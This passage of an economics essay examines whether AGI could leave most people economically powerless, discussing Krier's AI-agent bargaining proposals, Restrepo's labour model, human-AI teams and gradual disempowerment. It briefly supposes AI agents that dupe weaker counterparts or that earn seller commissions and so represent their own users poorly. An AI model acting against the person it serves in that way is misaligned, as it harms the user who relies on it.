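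But a bargainer can only get a good price for something that others want. Even the best agent couldn't sell the cook's meals for more than 2 cents, though it could help her much more if she owned land or had a legal right to clean air. Krier recognizes that the initial rights determine who ends up richer, and would start from existing law and change it democratically, which again depends on the state. He also expects the state to enforce contracts while gradually automating itself, and Kulveit and colleagues think this automation would make the state less responsive.

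One of Krier's proposals could weaken the right to refuse. To stop homeowners from holding out for absurd prices, he suggests taxing them on the price they claim. If the tax were 2% a year and an AI company would pay $10 million for a house, an owner who didn't want to move would have to claim at least $10 million and pay $200,000 a year to keep it. The rule is reasonable among neighbours with similar incomes, but it would let very rich buyers force out anyone who couldn't afford the tax.

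The agents might not be equally good either. A reader on the site of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, objected that people with more powerful agents could dupe the others. Krier compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests vouchers or a basic allocation of computing power for everyone. The comparison works for looking things up, but in a negotiation or a lawsuit it matters whether your agent is better than your opponent's. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists on AI agents in markets, the results will also depend on how companies design the agents and make money from them. An agent that earns a commission from sellers, for example, would represent a buyer poorly.

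### People combined with machines

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson suggest strengthening people instead of weakening AI, perhaps until people become "AI-assisted super-humans or human-AI symbiotes". The idea is attractive, and many people already work this way. A person who asks good questions and catches mistakes can make an AI far more productive.

In Restrepo's model, this advantage disappears. Before AGI, human skill and computing power multiply each other's value, but once machines can do all the bottleneck work, their contributions only add up. Together, the cook and a machine would produce 105 meals an hour, worth $2.10, and $2 of that would pay for the machine. Owning the machine would make her much richer, but combining her work with it would not. Similarly, for some years after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, a strong chess player with a program could do better than the program alone,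 but today's programs gain little from human help.

Human-AI teams could also produce things that people don't want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people working alone will probably have to compete with these teams before they compete with independent agents. If people in the teams defer to the AI about values, their work may drift from what people would have made on their own and still win customers because it is cheaper. Employers would see a person in charge and might not notice the change.

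Some customers may always want a person to do the work. People still watch human chess players even though programs are stronger. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power could make up for any missing human touch, which is an assumption about customers' tastes. If it is wrong, performers' and carers' wages could rise with their customers' wealth. The customers would still need an income, which in a fully automated economy would mostly come from what they owned.

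### Can the whole improve while its members lose out?

Civilization could therefore grow more capable while ceasing to serve most of its human members, without anyone using force. This would require machines that can do nearly all work cheaply, many people who own little, and governments that no longer depend on them. The cook would keep her right to refuse any offer. But refusing a bad job puts pressure on an employer only if the employer loses something, and a buyer who can get the same meal elsewhere for 2 cents loses nothing. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but in an AGI world "we would not be missed".

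The alignment claim relies on people's ability to refuse, so it faces a serious problem if their work is no longer needed. They would be like a worker who takes a terrible job to avoid hunger, except that even the terrible job might not pay enough to live on.

A less extreme outcome seems easier to reach. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people might stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over where civilization is going. Voluntarists could reasonably say that an order which keeps people rich and leaves them alone is serving them, even if it spends most of its resources on things they don't understand. Many people would accept that, but they would depend on the order continuing to provide for them and would have little power to change it if it stopped.

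The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Timing therefore matters, because people have a much better chance of securing shares in the machines, and courts that will protect those shares, before AI can replace workers. Until then, workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes.
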